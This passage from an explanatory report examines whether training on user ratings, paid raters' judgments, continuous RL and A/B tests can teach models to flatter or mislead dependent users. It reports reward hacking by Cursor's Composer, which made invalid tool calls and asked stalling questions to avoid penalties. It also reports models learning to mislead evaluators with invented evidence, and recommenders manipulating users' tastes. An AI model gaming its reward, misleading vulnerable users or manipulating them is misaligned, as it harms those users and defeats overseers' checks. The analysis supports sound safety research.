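Continued chat could ease the shortage of data described earlier, because it can be measured for every reply by whether the user answers within ten minutes. If it showed the same ten-point gap as ratings do in the 2% example, the easier case would take about 95,000 replies instead of millions. But it may well not show that gap, since someone who depends on a chatbot is likely to keep talking whatever it writes.

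The thumbs-up and continuation predictors agreed fairly well with the main reward model about which versions of the chatbot were better. But the team concluded that the predictors were unsuitable as direct rewards for reinforcement learning because they had four biases that a model could exploit.

| Bias | What users did | What the predictor learned |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed feedback | Skipped the thumbs-up on a clarifying question, then gave one to the final answer | To prefer long answers to questions |
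| Ending bias | Gave a thumbs-up when leaving, as the chatbot thanked them or wished them good night | To prefer flattering farewells |
| Uneven ratios | Gave a different mix of good and bad ratings in romantic role-play than when making images, for example | To recognize the activity instead of judging the reply |
| Confounding context | Had already shown in earlier messages whether they were satisfied | To rely on the user's mood instead of the latest reply |

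Delayed feedback and the ending bias distort the judgment of replies. They would give the model habits that it shows to everyone, much as Meta's other chatbot learned to say goodbye. The uneven ratios and the confounding context are more relevant here because they show a reward model inferring the user's situation from the text. The predictor was trained on ordinary ratings, with no user IDs and no labels for what the user was doing or whether he was happy. It learned to infer both because they helped it predict a thumbs-up.

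Nie and colleagues report that the predictors relied too heavily on context, but not that context reversed their ranking of replies. Without such a reversal, training on the predictors' scores would not reward a policy for misleading only some users. Suppose a predictor gives an honest reply a 12% chance of a thumbs-up from a contented user and a 4% chance from an irritated one, and gives a misleading reply 11% and 3%. The predictor has correctly detected the user's mood, which affects its scores far more than honesty does. But the honest reply scores one percentage point higher with both users, so training would favor it for both. If the irritated user's scores were instead 4% for the honest reply and 6% for the misleading one, training would favor misleading that user.

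If anything, this kind of shortcut could make targeting harder. A predictor that does well by recognizing a romantic role-play or a good mood gains less from learning the small differences between replies, and a preference that only 2% of users hold produces a very small difference.

The user's mood would matter more if training covered whole conversations. Meta trained its chatbots on one reply at a time, with the earlier conversation fixed, so the model gained nothing from putting someone in a good mood for later. If the reward covered many turns, earlier replies could affect later ratings. A model might then learn to make users attached to it, because attached users rate generously. Different users would probably need different treatment for this to work, so their generosity could give the model a reason to tell them apart, which it didn't in single-reply training.

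### Ranking replies instead of rewarding them directly

After finding these biases, Meta used the two predictors only to help choose training examples, through a method called *rejection sampling*. A model writes several replies to a message from live traffic, the scoring models rank them, and the chatbot is trained to imitate the best one if its score is high enough. The main reward model has the most influence, and the users' signals are an additional score.

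Ranking limits how far the chatbot can move in one step, since it can only imitate replies that some model already wrote. If 1% of candidate replies are misleading and each message has eight candidates, about 8% of messages will have at least one misleading candidate. Even a scorer that always ranked misleading replies first could therefore put them in at most about 8% of the training examples. Direct reinforcement learning with the same scorer could keep raising the probability of a misleading reply until it was nearly certain.

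However, ranking doesn't remove a signal that depends on the user. The candidates all answer the same message, so the user's general tendency to rate generously cancels out, leaving the predictor's estimate of which reply this sort of user would like best. If the predictor had learned that people who show a certain cue like misleading replies, it would favor those replies specifically in conversations with that cue. The effect would be weaker, though, and the annotators' preferences could outweigh it.

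The minimum score might reintroduce the effect of users' generosity. If the predicted thumbs-up counted toward it, messages from contented users would pass more often, and their conversations would make up more of the training set. Nie and colleagues don't specify whether it did. They did see a similar effect when they chose messages with low average scores for reinforcement learning. Longer conversations tended to score lower whatever the quality of the replies, and role-play and romantic chats ended up four times overrepresented. The team switched to choosing messages where the scores of different replies varied most. That fixes the imbalance, but it would also direct training toward any conversations where a cue made a misleading reply much more popular.

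### Why did version 12 fail?

The team had also seen a recent version fail. They check each new version by measuring how often a reward model scores its replies higher than the previous version's. Successful versions usually won 50% to 65% of the time. Version 12 won 70.7% according to a reward model based on users' conversations, but only 43.7% according to one based on conversations with Meta's own testers and contractors. In a week of live testing, it barely changed how regularly people used the chatbots (up 0.05%), and those who used them did so 2.9% less. The previous version had raised the same two measures by 4.5% and 18.2%.

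Nie and colleagues attribute this to overfitting. The training had pushed the chatbot toward replies that the reward model scored highly but had never learned to judge properly. One symptom was a surge in emojis. They cite version 12, along with the four biases, as a reason not to use the predictors of user behavior as direct rewards, although they don't show that those predictors caused the failure. For later versions, they aimed for a win rate of 60% and capped it at 65%, and engagement rose again.

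The limit protects against a reward model that is wrong about users in general, but it would do little against one that correctly predicts what a few of them prefer. If a new version matched the old one except in the 2% of conversations where a cue appears, and the reward model scored the new reply higher in all of those, the overall win rate would be 51%, well within Meta's limit. The live test wouldn't help much either. It exposed the problem with version 12 because engagement fell, whereas replies that gameable users enjoy would probably raise engagement a little.

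In another experiment, Meta's team found that a chatbot can treat users differently even when the reward does not encourage it. They removed all emojis from the reward model's input, so emojis could no longer raise the score. The chatbot's average still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 emojis per reply over 120 training steps, because it was copying the style of earlier messages. Flattery might spread through a conversation in the same way. Sharma and colleagues found that most conversations with reality distortion potential escalated, with users asking for confirmation and building on whatever Claude confirmed. A tester who found a model more sycophantic toward dependent users would have to rule out such imitation before concluding that ratings had taught it to target them.

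### Does removing identity remove the cues?

Companies' assurances about feedback are mostly about protecting users' identities. Anthropic and Google take steps to separate chats from users' accounts. Nie and colleagues report that Meta automatically checks conversations for identifying details and filters them for safety before they reach annotators or are used in training. Anthropic keeps rated conversations longer than ordinary ones, which is why its researchers could study a year of ratings. OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update describes how ratings were included in the reward, but doesn't discuss removing identifying information from them.

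Less is known about companion apps, where users like those in therapy-talk may be most common. Nie and colleagues, who work on a competing product, call the methods behind Character.AI and Replika opaque.

These measures protect privacy but leave most cues in place. A filter that deletes a man's name, employer and phone number still leaves his remark that nobody else understands him. Deleting such remarks too would make the assistant's replies worse, because someone who writes that she has stopped eating or wants to die needs a different reply from other users.

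Meta's selection of training data could also weaken the signal or strengthen it. The company can't train on all its traffic, so it discards messages that closely resemble others and limits each character to 3% of the conversations. If many dependent users write to similar characters in similar words, these rules would remove many of their messages and leave fewer examples of any cue they share. But the rules would also remove common messages from everyone else, so a rare kind of user who writes in an unusual way could make up a larger share of the training set than of the traffic. The effect depends on how distinctive gameable users' messages are, which Meta has not reported.

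## Can paid raters' judgments teach a model to target users?

Companies can train models on paid raters' judgments instead of users' feedback, as Meta did with its main reward model. Someone who isn't tempted by bad advice seems less likely to reward it. Williams and colleagues think raters are exploitable too, because they also have limited information and make mistakes. But they expect raters to be harder to target. The model usually has no information about the person who will judge its reply, so it can only learn tricks that work on average across all the raters.

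In the pooled-reward formula, a cue matters because it changes the probability that the rater is gameable. A cue can do this with user feedback because the same person writes the message and rates the reply. If a company instead assigns logged conversations to raters at random, nothing in a conversation is related to who judges it. For example, if 2% of raters approve of any reply with a warm tone, they make up 2% of the raters in every context, so no cue can identify conversations where they are the majority.

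Williams and colleagues make an exception for raters who chat with the model themselves, because their messages can identify them. Some raters chatted with the model for the paper behind Anthropic's HH-RLHF data.

The anonymity argument is about whether a model can target the rater, but a rater's judgment of someone else's conversation might still reward misleading the user in it. The rater reads the user's messages, including any remark that suggests the user is lonely or trusting. If raters prefer a different kind of reply after reading such a remark, their judgments can teach the model to reply differently to such users, even if all the raters think alike.

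### How anonymous are raters?

Companies may not assign raters to conversations at random. If a company sends Hindi conversations to Hindi speakers and medical ones to nurses, the context predicts who will judge, and a model could learn what each group tends to overlook. When one AI judge scores every reply, a trick that exploits that judge's quirks can work every time, even without clues about who is judging.

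Meta's data give a rough indication of how much raters reveal about their tastes when they chat live. If raters' messages revealed their tastes clearly, a reward model should be able to use those messages to predict which replies they prefer. The last reward model for which Nie and colleagues report results picked the preferred reply in 74.6% of logged pairs, but in only 65.0% of live ones. On live data collected after they were trained, Meta's reward models generally did little better than chance. This is mild evidence that the models learned little about individual raters, although the two replies in each pair may also have been harder to tell apart in live chats.

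The role a rater plays could matter more than her personality. Suppose a company asks raters to play different kinds of user, and one writes as a man who trusts the chatbot completely. If she rates replies by how much they would please him, she rewards flattery of users who sound trusting, much as the simulated users in therapy-talk linked a cue to a reward for flattery. Under Meta's published instructions, live raters instead judge how engaging the replies are, or mildly challenge the character to see whether it stays in role.

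### What does a rater see in a gullible user's conversation?

Suppose a rater compares two replies to the man who wants to stop his blood-pressure tablets and has written that only the assistant understands him. One reply tells him to speak to his doctor first, and the other says he knows his own body and can stop. The rater has no medication she wants to stop taking, so she will probably recognize the flattery and mark it down. His remark about the assistant may even make her stricter, because it suggests he will do whatever the assistant tells him. If so, her judgment protects him more than it protects other users.

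The rater is less reliable when she can't check a claim. Suppose the second reply cites a nonexistent clinical trial in which most patients stopped safely. A rater with a few minutes per conversation may believe it. But she would probably also believe it in the conversation with the woman who checks medical advice with her pharmacist, so this error mostly teaches a model to mislead everyone. It could lead to targeting if the woman had pasted in the leaflet that came with her tablets, which contradicts the claim, and the man had pasted in nothing. The model could then learn to invent evidence when users don't supply their own, and those users may be especially likely to be trusting.

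A paid rater who sees only what the user saw would also miss hidden tool errors, such as the failed bookings, whoever the user is. The company can remedy this by showing raters the tool's output, an option it lacks when the ratings come from users.

Misplaced empathy is the most direct way raters' judgments can teach a model to target users. Suppose the second reply, instead of telling the man he can stop, says that he has been carrying a lot and that wanting a break from the tablets makes sense, and doesn't mention the doctor. Because he sounds lonely, a rater may find this reply kind and the frank one cold. The same rater may prefer the frank reply in the woman's conversation.

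In a made-up example, 60% of raters prefer the soothing reply in his conversation and 20% prefer it in hers. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the soothing reply has a higher reward than the other reply in his conversation and a lower one in hers. If the model initially gave the soothing reply 10% of the time in both conversations, and the training pressure $\beta$ is 5, the best policy gives it 46% of the time in his and 0.01% of the time in hers. This can happen even if none of the raters is gullible.

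The cue also doesn't have to be reliable. When users rate their own conversations, misleading people who show a cue raises ratings only if enough of them are gameable. Paid raters react to the remark itself, so it doesn't matter how many of the people who write it would have liked the soothing reply. The model would give that reply to lonely-sounding people in general, including many who would have preferred the warning. It would also need less data to learn this, because every comparison in such a conversation is informative. About 200 comparisons would be enough to detect a 60% preference with the statistical test used earlier.

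### Can training make raters worse at spotting errors?

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training makes wrong answers more convincing to people. In one task, a model with 7 billion weights read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the other, a similar-sized model wrote programs. The researchers trained the first model using reward models based on human judgments. They rewarded the second when a program passed its two simplest tests, because people checking code in a pilot study had mostly relied on simple tests.

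They then recruited 35 experienced readers and 10 students who could program. The readers had three minutes to judge each answer, the students had ten minutes to judge each program, and both groups earned more for correct judgments. After training, the models were barely more accurate, but people approved of their output more often.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Wrong output approved before training | Wrong output approved after training |
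|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The trained reading model invented evidence that people found more convincing, including statistics, and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The programs became harder to read, and faulty ones passed the tests the students wrote. Depending on the setup, 71% to 90% of evaluators made more errors with the trained model than with the original. This result fits the anonymity argument, since the models had no information about individual evaluators and seem to have exploited weaknesses that most evaluators shared.

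Later work casts doubt on the cause. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the original study's code. (Carroll also co-led the therapy-talk study.) They found that the reward models in the reading task weren't given the passage, so they could reward a plausible argument but couldn't check the answer. The model being trained was given only the start of the passage, which in 86–88% of cases didn't contain enough information to answer the question. In the programming task, about a third of the problem descriptions were also cut short.

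When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full passages, switched to a newer model and made some smaller changes, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They ran this only with the general reward model and didn't repeat the evaluation with people. Wen's team replied that it had left the information out deliberately, because real evaluators can't check everything either.

The dispute makes the experiment weak evidence about RLHF in general. It is better evidence about training in which neither the model nor its reward has access to the facts, which can also happen when raters judge medical advice or a booking they can't see. The tasks didn't include users with different traits, so the model couldn't have learned to target particular users.

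Raters may also misjudge advice because they rate it before anyone knows how it turned out. *RLHS* (2025) reports a study of people in a marketplace setting, using Llama-3-8B. Participants' average satisfaction with a model trained on immediate feedback was 3.74 at first, but fell significantly in hindsight. A model trained on feedback that included partial hindsight scored 3.71 in hindsight, significantly higher than the first model's hindsight score. A company could show raters what happened later in a conversation, such as the user returning to complain, but most harm from bad advice would never appear there.

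### What happens when raters have to agree?

Companies sometimes ask several raters to judge the same pair of replies and keep only the pairs on which the raters agree. Nie and colleagues tested this with pairs from Meta's user traffic, each judged by three raters. They trained one reward model only on unanimous pairs, another on all three judgments of every pair, and a third on one randomly chosen judgment per pair.

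Requiring raters to agree on the training data hardly affected accuracy. On test pairs where the raters were unanimous, the models that scored each reply separately were right 70.9%, 70.6% and 71.0% of the time, compared with 66.8% for an untrained baseline. On a test set with one randomly chosen judgment per pair, none of them beat the baseline's 59.0% by much more than a point. Nie and colleagues conclude that single judgments are too noisy for testing a reward model but good enough for training one on engagement, and that tasks requiring factual precision may need stricter agreement.

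Accuracy depends only on which reply wins, so it may not show how keeping only the pairs on which all three raters agree affects minority preferences. If a share $m$ of raters prefer the misleading reply in some context, and the three judge independently, then all three prefer it with probability $m^3$ and all three reject it with probability $(1-m)^3$.

| Raters who prefer the misleading reply | Unanimous pairs that favor it | Pairs that remain |
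|---|---|---|
| 2% | Less than 0.001% | 94% |
| 20% | 1.5% | 52% |
| 60% | 77% | 28% |

A few odd raters therefore lose almost all their influence, including any who have good reasons to disagree. But requiring agreement strengthens an error that most raters make. Requiring three raters to agree cubes the odds, which triples the gap in reward under the Bradley-Terry model and has the same effect on the best policy as tripling $\beta$. In the tablet example, the lonely man would get the soothing reply 98% of the time instead of 46%.

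The last column works in the other direction. Raters disagree most in contested conversations, so fewer of the pairs left after requiring agreement come from those conversations, and a reward model may not have enough of them to learn that such conversations are different. If it does learn this, requiring agreement makes the targeting sharper.

### Do reward models and AI judges react to who the user is?

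Harry, Ngong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas*, gave three public reward models the same answers to 127 questions but varied the description of the user, using six psychological types they had derived from Reddit posts. When the description was of a distressed and vulnerable user, scores from one model, ArmoRM, were 0.76 standard deviations higher than with no description, while scores from the other two were about 1.1 standard deviations lower.

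The result doesn't support Harry and colleagues' warning that training on these scores would teach models to favor or neglect vulnerable users, depending on the reward model. They scored only one answer per question, so the user descriptions may have shifted the scores of all answers equally, which wouldn't affect training. The two models that lowered their scores for distressed users also lowered them about as much for driven, assertive users, so the presence of any description may have lowered the scores. The two-reply check suggested earlier for Anthropic's preference model would be more informative.

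The team also asked three chat models, including GPT-4o, to answer the questions for each type of user. The answers changed when the prompt included any description of the user, but differed little between types. This is some evidence that ordinary post-training hadn't taught these models to treat distressed users very differently. However, the team measured overall similarity in meaning, which could miss a single omitted warning.

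AI judges can rate advice as less safe when they are told that the user is vulnerable. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's o3 rate the safety of health and financial advice from three leading chat models. The advice scored about 5 out of 7 when o3 had no information about the user, about 3 when it had the profile of a highly vulnerable user, and 5 to 6 when the profile showed low vulnerability. The researchers instructed o3 to take the profile into account, and they didn't check its scores against human experts.

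In a second experiment, Kempermann and colleagues expanded the users' questions with details that people said they would be likely to disclose or that professionals considered relevant to safety. The chat models' advice still scored lower when the judge had the full profile. So the facts that make advice dangerous for someone may never appear in the conversation, and a rater who reads only the log could mistakenly approve advice that is unsafe for that user. The model couldn't learn to target the user from this mistake, because the missing facts aren't in its context either.

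Other judges seem to pay too little attention to context. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models as safety judges, mostly on users' requests. Explaining recent slang and events raised the judges' average F1 score, a measure of accuracy between 0 and 1, by 0.06. But when the instructions gave a different definition of what is safe, the judges mostly kept to their own. The paper also cites a 2025 study by In and colleagues in which common safety judges missed many harms that depended on the user's profile.

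A judge that ignores the user doesn't teach targeting by itself, but the same mild penalty for every user may not be enough to prevent it. A company that instructs the judge to "be stricter when the user seems dependent" would need to test whether the judge follows that instruction.

High accuracy on personal preferences also does not show that a reward model uses cues about the user. In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), reward models picked the reply that suited a particular user's stated needs 70–75% of the time without seeing the user's profile. They could do this because personal needs overlap with what most people want, such as clear structure and constructive advice.

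Irrelevant personal details can change how a reward model ranks replies. In *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, Kumar, He and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on public preference data and then added short statements to the replies. A model trained on votes from a legal-advice forum preferred a reply that began "I am a woman" to the identical reply without that statement in 98.8% of cases. Adding the statement only to the worse of two replies lowered the model's accuracy by about 18 points. Models with different initial biases developed similar ones after training on the forum data, which suggests that the bias came largely from the human preferences. However, the statement described whoever wrote the reply, so the experiment didn't test how reward models treat different users.

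Kumar and colleagues greatly reduced the effect by adding copies of the training pairs that had random statements attached but kept the original preferences. A developer could try the same with remarks such as "you're the only one who understands me", to teach the reward model to ignore them. But the method assumes that the remark shouldn't change which reply is better. That is reasonable for a question about blood-pressure tablets, but much less so when the user is in distress and needs a different kind of help.

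## Does it matter whether a model is retrained in rounds or learns continuously?

Most of the calculations so far assume that a company collects ratings once, trains on them and stops, but companies repeat this process. A rare reply that gets good ratings can become more common with each round, as in the therapy-talk experiment. Users then rate it more often, so the next round is based on better evidence about it.

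In the 2% example, suppose a company collects 100,000 rated conversations per round and the model at first gives a misleading reply one time in a thousand. Where the better cue appears, misleading replies lead by 10.3 points. With the training pressure used earlier ($\beta = 20$), each round multiplies the odds of a misleading reply there by $e^{20 \times 0.103}$, about 7.8.

| Round | Replies that mislead, where the cue appears | Ratings of those replies |
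|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 2 |
| 2 | 0.8% | 15 |
| 3 | 5.8% | 115 |
| 4 | 33% | 645 |
| 5 | 79% | 1,570 |

The five rounds produce about 2,300 ratings of misleading replies to users who show the cue. If the company had collected all 500,000 conversations from the original model and trained once, it would have about ten such ratings.

The table is too optimistic about the first rounds. Two ratings can't show that misleading replies do better, and there is about a one in eight chance that both are thumbs-down. The same round would contain about 98 ratings of misleading replies to everyone else, and these would be mostly thumbs-down and might teach the model to stop misleading anyone.

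The odds also keep multiplying only if each round starts from the previous round's model. If the company restarted from the same original model every time, with a penalty for moving away from it, the odds would rise 7.8-fold once and stay there. Meta's method seems to be in between. Nie and colleagues describe starting from a saved copy of Llama 3.1, so a model's habits would reach the next version mainly through the training data, which include recent models' replies to recent messages.

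Continuous learning is retraining in very short rounds. It puts users' ratings to use sooner and leaves people less time to check each update, though it doesn't make users rate any faster.

### How long is a round?

In the therapy-talk experiment, harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds, even though Williams and colleagues reduced the size of the training steps by a tenth after each round. Nobody reviewed the model between rounds, although an AI judge filtered the data in some runs.

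Meta's cycle is much slower, with fifteen versions in about fifteen months. Before a release, the team runs automated safety tests and has people try to provoke bad behavior. It also runs a week-long A/B test of every update, typically with 10% of traffic on each version.

At the other extreme, Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, reported in March 2026 that it can release a new version of Composer, its coding model, every five hours. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how the company collects billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current version, turns them into rewards and updates all the model's weights. It then runs automated tests to check that the new version isn't significantly worse before releasing it.

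| Training loop | Time per round | Checks between rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-talk | No real users to wait for | None, or an AI filter on the data |
| Meta's characters | About a month | Automated tests, human testers, week-long A/B test |
| Cursor's Composer | About five hours | Automated tests |

Cursor could therefore release more than thirty versions in the time Meta spends on one A/B test. It can also correct a mistake just as quickly once someone notices it.

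A short retraining cycle is riskier when harm takes time to appear. Composer's users usually respond within an hour of a suggested edit, and by then they may well know whether the code works. But a man who stops taking his blood-pressure tablets may feel fine for weeks. With a five-hour cycle, a company could train on his thumbs-up to the model's reply and build dozens more versions from there before he had reason to regret that rating. Meta's monthly cycle leaves more time for complaints, but the company would still have to connect a complaint to the earlier reply.

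### What did Cursor's models learn from live users?

Cursor first used this method on Tab, a model that predicts a programmer's next change to the code. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give a simplified version of the reward: 0.75 if the user accepts a suggestion, −0.25 if the user rejects it, and 0 if the model suggests nothing. If $p$ is the chance that the user will accept, the average reward for making a suggestion is

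$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

The model therefore does best by making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. After training, it made 21% fewer suggestions, but users accepted them 28% more often. The number of accepted suggestions would have stayed about the same, with far fewer rejected ones.

In this real product, users' reactions teach a shared model when to act and when to hold back. The information relevant to that decision could concern the user as well as the code. According to the post, GitHub Copilot, a rival tool, decided whether to show a suggestion using eleven pieces of information, including whether the user had accepted the previous one. A model that suggests less to someone who keeps rejecting suggestions is adapting to that person, in this case harmlessly.

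Tab also gets far more feedback than a chatbot. It handles over 400 million requests a day, and users accept or reject every suggestion it shows. Cursor releases new versions quickly because its training method needs feedback on the current model's output. Deploying a version of Tab and collecting the data for the next step takes one and a half to two hours.

Composer's rewards come from what users do after it responds. Cursor doesn't publish the reward formula. It reports that in an A/B test of Composer 1.5, edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and response times fell by 10.3%.

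Composer also learned two ways to exploit the reward. The first involved tool calls, which Composer often needs to make, for example to read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call, so Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, avoiding a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

Composer's second trick was to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Part of its reward depended on its edits, and it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. This trick was harder to recognize because asking a question is often the right thing to do. In Tab, Cursor deliberately gave silence a higher reward than a poor suggestion, but the same kind of incentive went too far in Composer. The rate of edits would have collapsed if the team hadn't noticed the problem while monitoring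 the model and changed the reward.

Composer behaved differently when a task looked likely to fail or an edit looked risky, so both tricks show that live feedback can teach a commercial model a bad habit that appears only in certain contexts. Such a habit is closer to targeting than flattering everyone is. But Cursor doesn't report that the tricks depended on who the user was, and neither required a user whose feedback could be gamed. Both came from gaps in how Cursor turned users' behavior into rewards.

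Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are harder to get away with in live training, because real users trying to get something done are less forgiving than a simulation, and each attempt is in effect a bug report. This argument is reasonable for programmers, who can often see that their code doesn't work, but much weaker for users who like a misleading reply and so have no reason to complain. The question-asking habit also lowered the overall rate of edits, which the team could see, but a habit limited to 2% of users would barely change such an average.

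### Do fresh conversations make training more effective?

To test this, Meta trained two copies of the same chatbot with reinforcement learning, one on prompts from conversations with the latest version and the other on prompts from conversations with earlier versions. In an A/B test, training on the newer prompts increased how much active users used the chatbots by 10.6% and how regularly people used them by 1.6%.

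The two copies differed only in their training prompts. Both wrote new replies during training, and a reward model scored them, so the test doesn't measure the value of fresh ratings. It suggests that a model improves more when it trains on the conversations it is now likely to have. If a new version has become more flattering, only recent conversations would contain users' responses to that flattery, including any cues about who enjoys it.

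Reward models benefit from fresh data too. A reward model that Meta trained on data up to mid-November 2024 picked the preferred reply in 61.9% of the logged pairs from the next batch. A model whose training data also included that batch did so in 74.2%. Frequent retraining would help a reward model keep up with changes in what the policy writes, including any new way of pleasing a small group.

The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) gives similar evidence from a recommender system, a program that chooses what to show each user. Kuaishou, a Chinese video app, tested a model that learned from viewers' reactions. It trained one copy only on videos chosen by an older system, and another on about the same amount of data, including videos the new system had chosen.

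| Change from the previous model, main app | Without its own choices | With its own choices |
|---|---|---|
| Time in the app | +0.17% | +0.23% |
| Videos viewed | −0.9% | +0.7% |
| Likes | −0.2% | +2.9% |
| Comments | −5.0% | +6.4% |

Kuaishou's reward is also relevant here because it ranks how long someone watched a video against that person's own history with videos of similar length. The top quarter of scores in each batch count as successes, and an explicit "dislike" counts as a failure. Ranking people against themselves removes differences in how long they generally watch, much as comparing replies to one prompt removes differences in how generously people rate. It leaves differences in what each person likes, and both serving people well and targeting them depend on those differences.

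### Can users tell the model which reply they want?

A rating can reinforce only a reply the model has already written, so training on ratings may miss a misleading reply that the model rarely writes. A written comment can describe a reply the model hasn't yet produced. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) studied a collection of over a million ChatGPT conversations and classified 26.5% of users' messages as second attempts with some feedback, such as a request for more detail. Only 1.25% expressed praise or satisfaction.

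In one of their two methods, a model uses such a message to rewrite its earlier reply. Training then makes the rewrite more likely and the original less likely. Over many conversations, the shared model learns to give the improved answer the first time.

Suppose the man with the blood-pressure tablets writes, "Stop sending me to the doctor and just tell me it's fine." A safety-trained model probably wouldn't say so, but it might apologize and leave out the doctor. Training on that exchange would teach it to leave out the doctor sooner with people who write like him. It wouldn't have had to find the softer reply by chance. The woman who checks with her pharmacist would be less likely to send such a message, so the model wouldn't learn the same thing from her conversations.

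Jin and colleagues discard rewrites that score lower than the original, but their reward model's scores depend on a summary of the user's preferences. If the summary described the user as disliking warnings, the filter might keep the softer reply. Their second method uses the same reward model more directly, by scoring 64 of the model's replies to a message and training the model to favor the highest-scoring one over the lowest.

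They also used a language model to infer what 5,000 of these users wanted. It classified 84.5% as preferring a serious tone and 4.9% a casual one, and 49.9% as wanting long answers and 36% short ones. So real users seem to want different replies, and a model can infer some of these preferences from their conversations. But these are differences in style, and they don't show that some users prefer to be misled.

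The experiment also didn't collect new feedback from users as the model improved. The researchers kept users' messages from conversations with ChatGPT but replaced ChatGPT's replies with ones from Llama-3.1-8B, so the users' reactions were to replies the trained model hadn't written. Nobody then talked to the improved model to provide the next round of feedback. Jin and colleagues present continual learning from such repeated feedback as the long-term aim.

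### Can A/B tests select a model that targets?

A/B testing is a second way for users' reactions to shape a model. The results help developers decide which version to keep, and the next round of training may build on that version, even though the test itself doesn't adjust the weights.

Suppose a company has two versions of a model that are identical except that version B misleads everyone who shows the better cue from the 2% example. This raises average approval from 59.8% to 60.0%. If the company collects 10,000 rated conversations with each version and keeps the one with the higher approval, it will keep B about 62% of the time. With 100,000 each, it will keep B about 82% of the time.

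A company can therefore end up keeping a targeting model after an A/B test, but the test is an inefficient way to find one. To detect the difference with the statistical test used earlier, the company would need about 1.8 million rated conversations, split evenly between the two versions. If it compared only the conversations where the cue appears, it would need to collect about 35,000 in total, with or without the cue. A reward model can learn from that narrower comparison because it takes the conversation as input, while an A/B test combines the relevant 2% of conversations with the 98% in which nothing changed.

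Real versions also differ in many other ways. If those differences typically moved approval by about a percentage point in either direction, B's advantage would raise its chance of winning only from 50% to 58%, even with unlimited ratings. The test also wouldn't show which conversations had produced the gain, so it couldn't guide the next round of training. And it could select for targeting only if training had already produced some.

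Selection can matter more when it measures something that training ignores. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, studied systems that can do better by changing the people or data they will encounter later. In one test, a learner repeatedly chose whether to cooperate with its future self. If it cooperated, it lost half a point immediately and gained one point on the next turn. The researchers trained it only for immediate reward and, as expected, with ordinary training it almost always learned not to cooperate.

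They then trained many copies in parallel and repeatedly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Cooperation now became common, especially with large populations and frequent selection. Copies that happened to cooperate later scored higher, so selection kept them even though training discouraged cooperation.

A chatbot company could create the same mismatch. Meta trains on single replies, but its A/B tests measure use over a whole week, so they favor a version whose users keep coming back. This pressure is probably weak at Meta, because it released only about one version a month, and Krueger and colleagues needed large populations and frequent selection to get the strongest effect. The pressure would be stronger if a company automatically tested dozens of versions a day.

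Krueger and colleagues tried moving learners between environments so that they didn't benefit from their own earlier choices. A company could similarly switch users between versions during an A/B test. The method worked well in simple tests but not in a simulated news recommender.

Training for immediate reward also sometimes failed without any selection. Another type of learner kept cooperating in three of five runs. It usually repeated its previous choice, so it credited the current choice with a benefit that came from the previous one. A chatbot could make a similar mistake if early flattery put users in a good mood and they then gave a thumbs-up to whatever came next. Methods such as GRPO avoid this because they compare replies to the same prompt, so the user's mood cancels out.

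### What if a model can gain by changing its users?

Research on recommender systems suggests what could happen if training rewarded long-term success. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan and colleagues simulated users whose tastes change in response to what they see, and compared a recommender trained for immediate engagement with one trained for engagement over time.

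| Recommender | Engagement | Value by users' original tastes |
|---|---|---|
| Trained for immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 |
| Trained for long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 |
| Long-term, with a penalty for changing tastes | 5.28 | 6.21 |

The long-term recommender got more engagement by moving users toward tastes that were easier to satisfy. Its recommendations had almost no value when judged by users' original tastes. The immediate recommender also shifted users' tastes, but less. A penalty for changing tastes largely solved the problem in the simulation, but reduced engagement by about 30%. Carroll and colleagues designed the simulation so that manipulation would increase engagement, and they caution that real users may behave differently.

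In that study, the recommender pushed a group of similar users in one direction. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, found something closer to targeting. Their recommender showed each simulated user thirty political articles from left-wing, centrist or right-wing sources. They designed the simulated users so that showing partisans articles from the opposing side made them more likely to click on articles from their own side later. The recommender had no direct data on a user's politics, only how many articles from each source it had shown the user and how many of those the user had clicked.

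With left-wing users, the system spent roughly the first quarter of the session finding out what they liked. It then showed them mostly right-wing articles, which they rarely clicked. In the second half it switched to left-wing articles, which they now clicked more often. It did the reverse with right-wing users. Centrists, whom it couldn't polarize, mostly got what they already liked. It used the same strategies on new users whose preferences hadn't appeared in training.

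So one shared model can learn to identify susceptible users from their behavior, manipulate them and leave others alone. Training consistently produced this strategy, even though a crude strategy of trying articles at random and then sticking with the most popular source got similar rewards. But the simulation was tiny, with five types of user in training, and its reward covered the whole session, so the model gained from later clicks in a way that a chatbot trained on single replies wouldn't.

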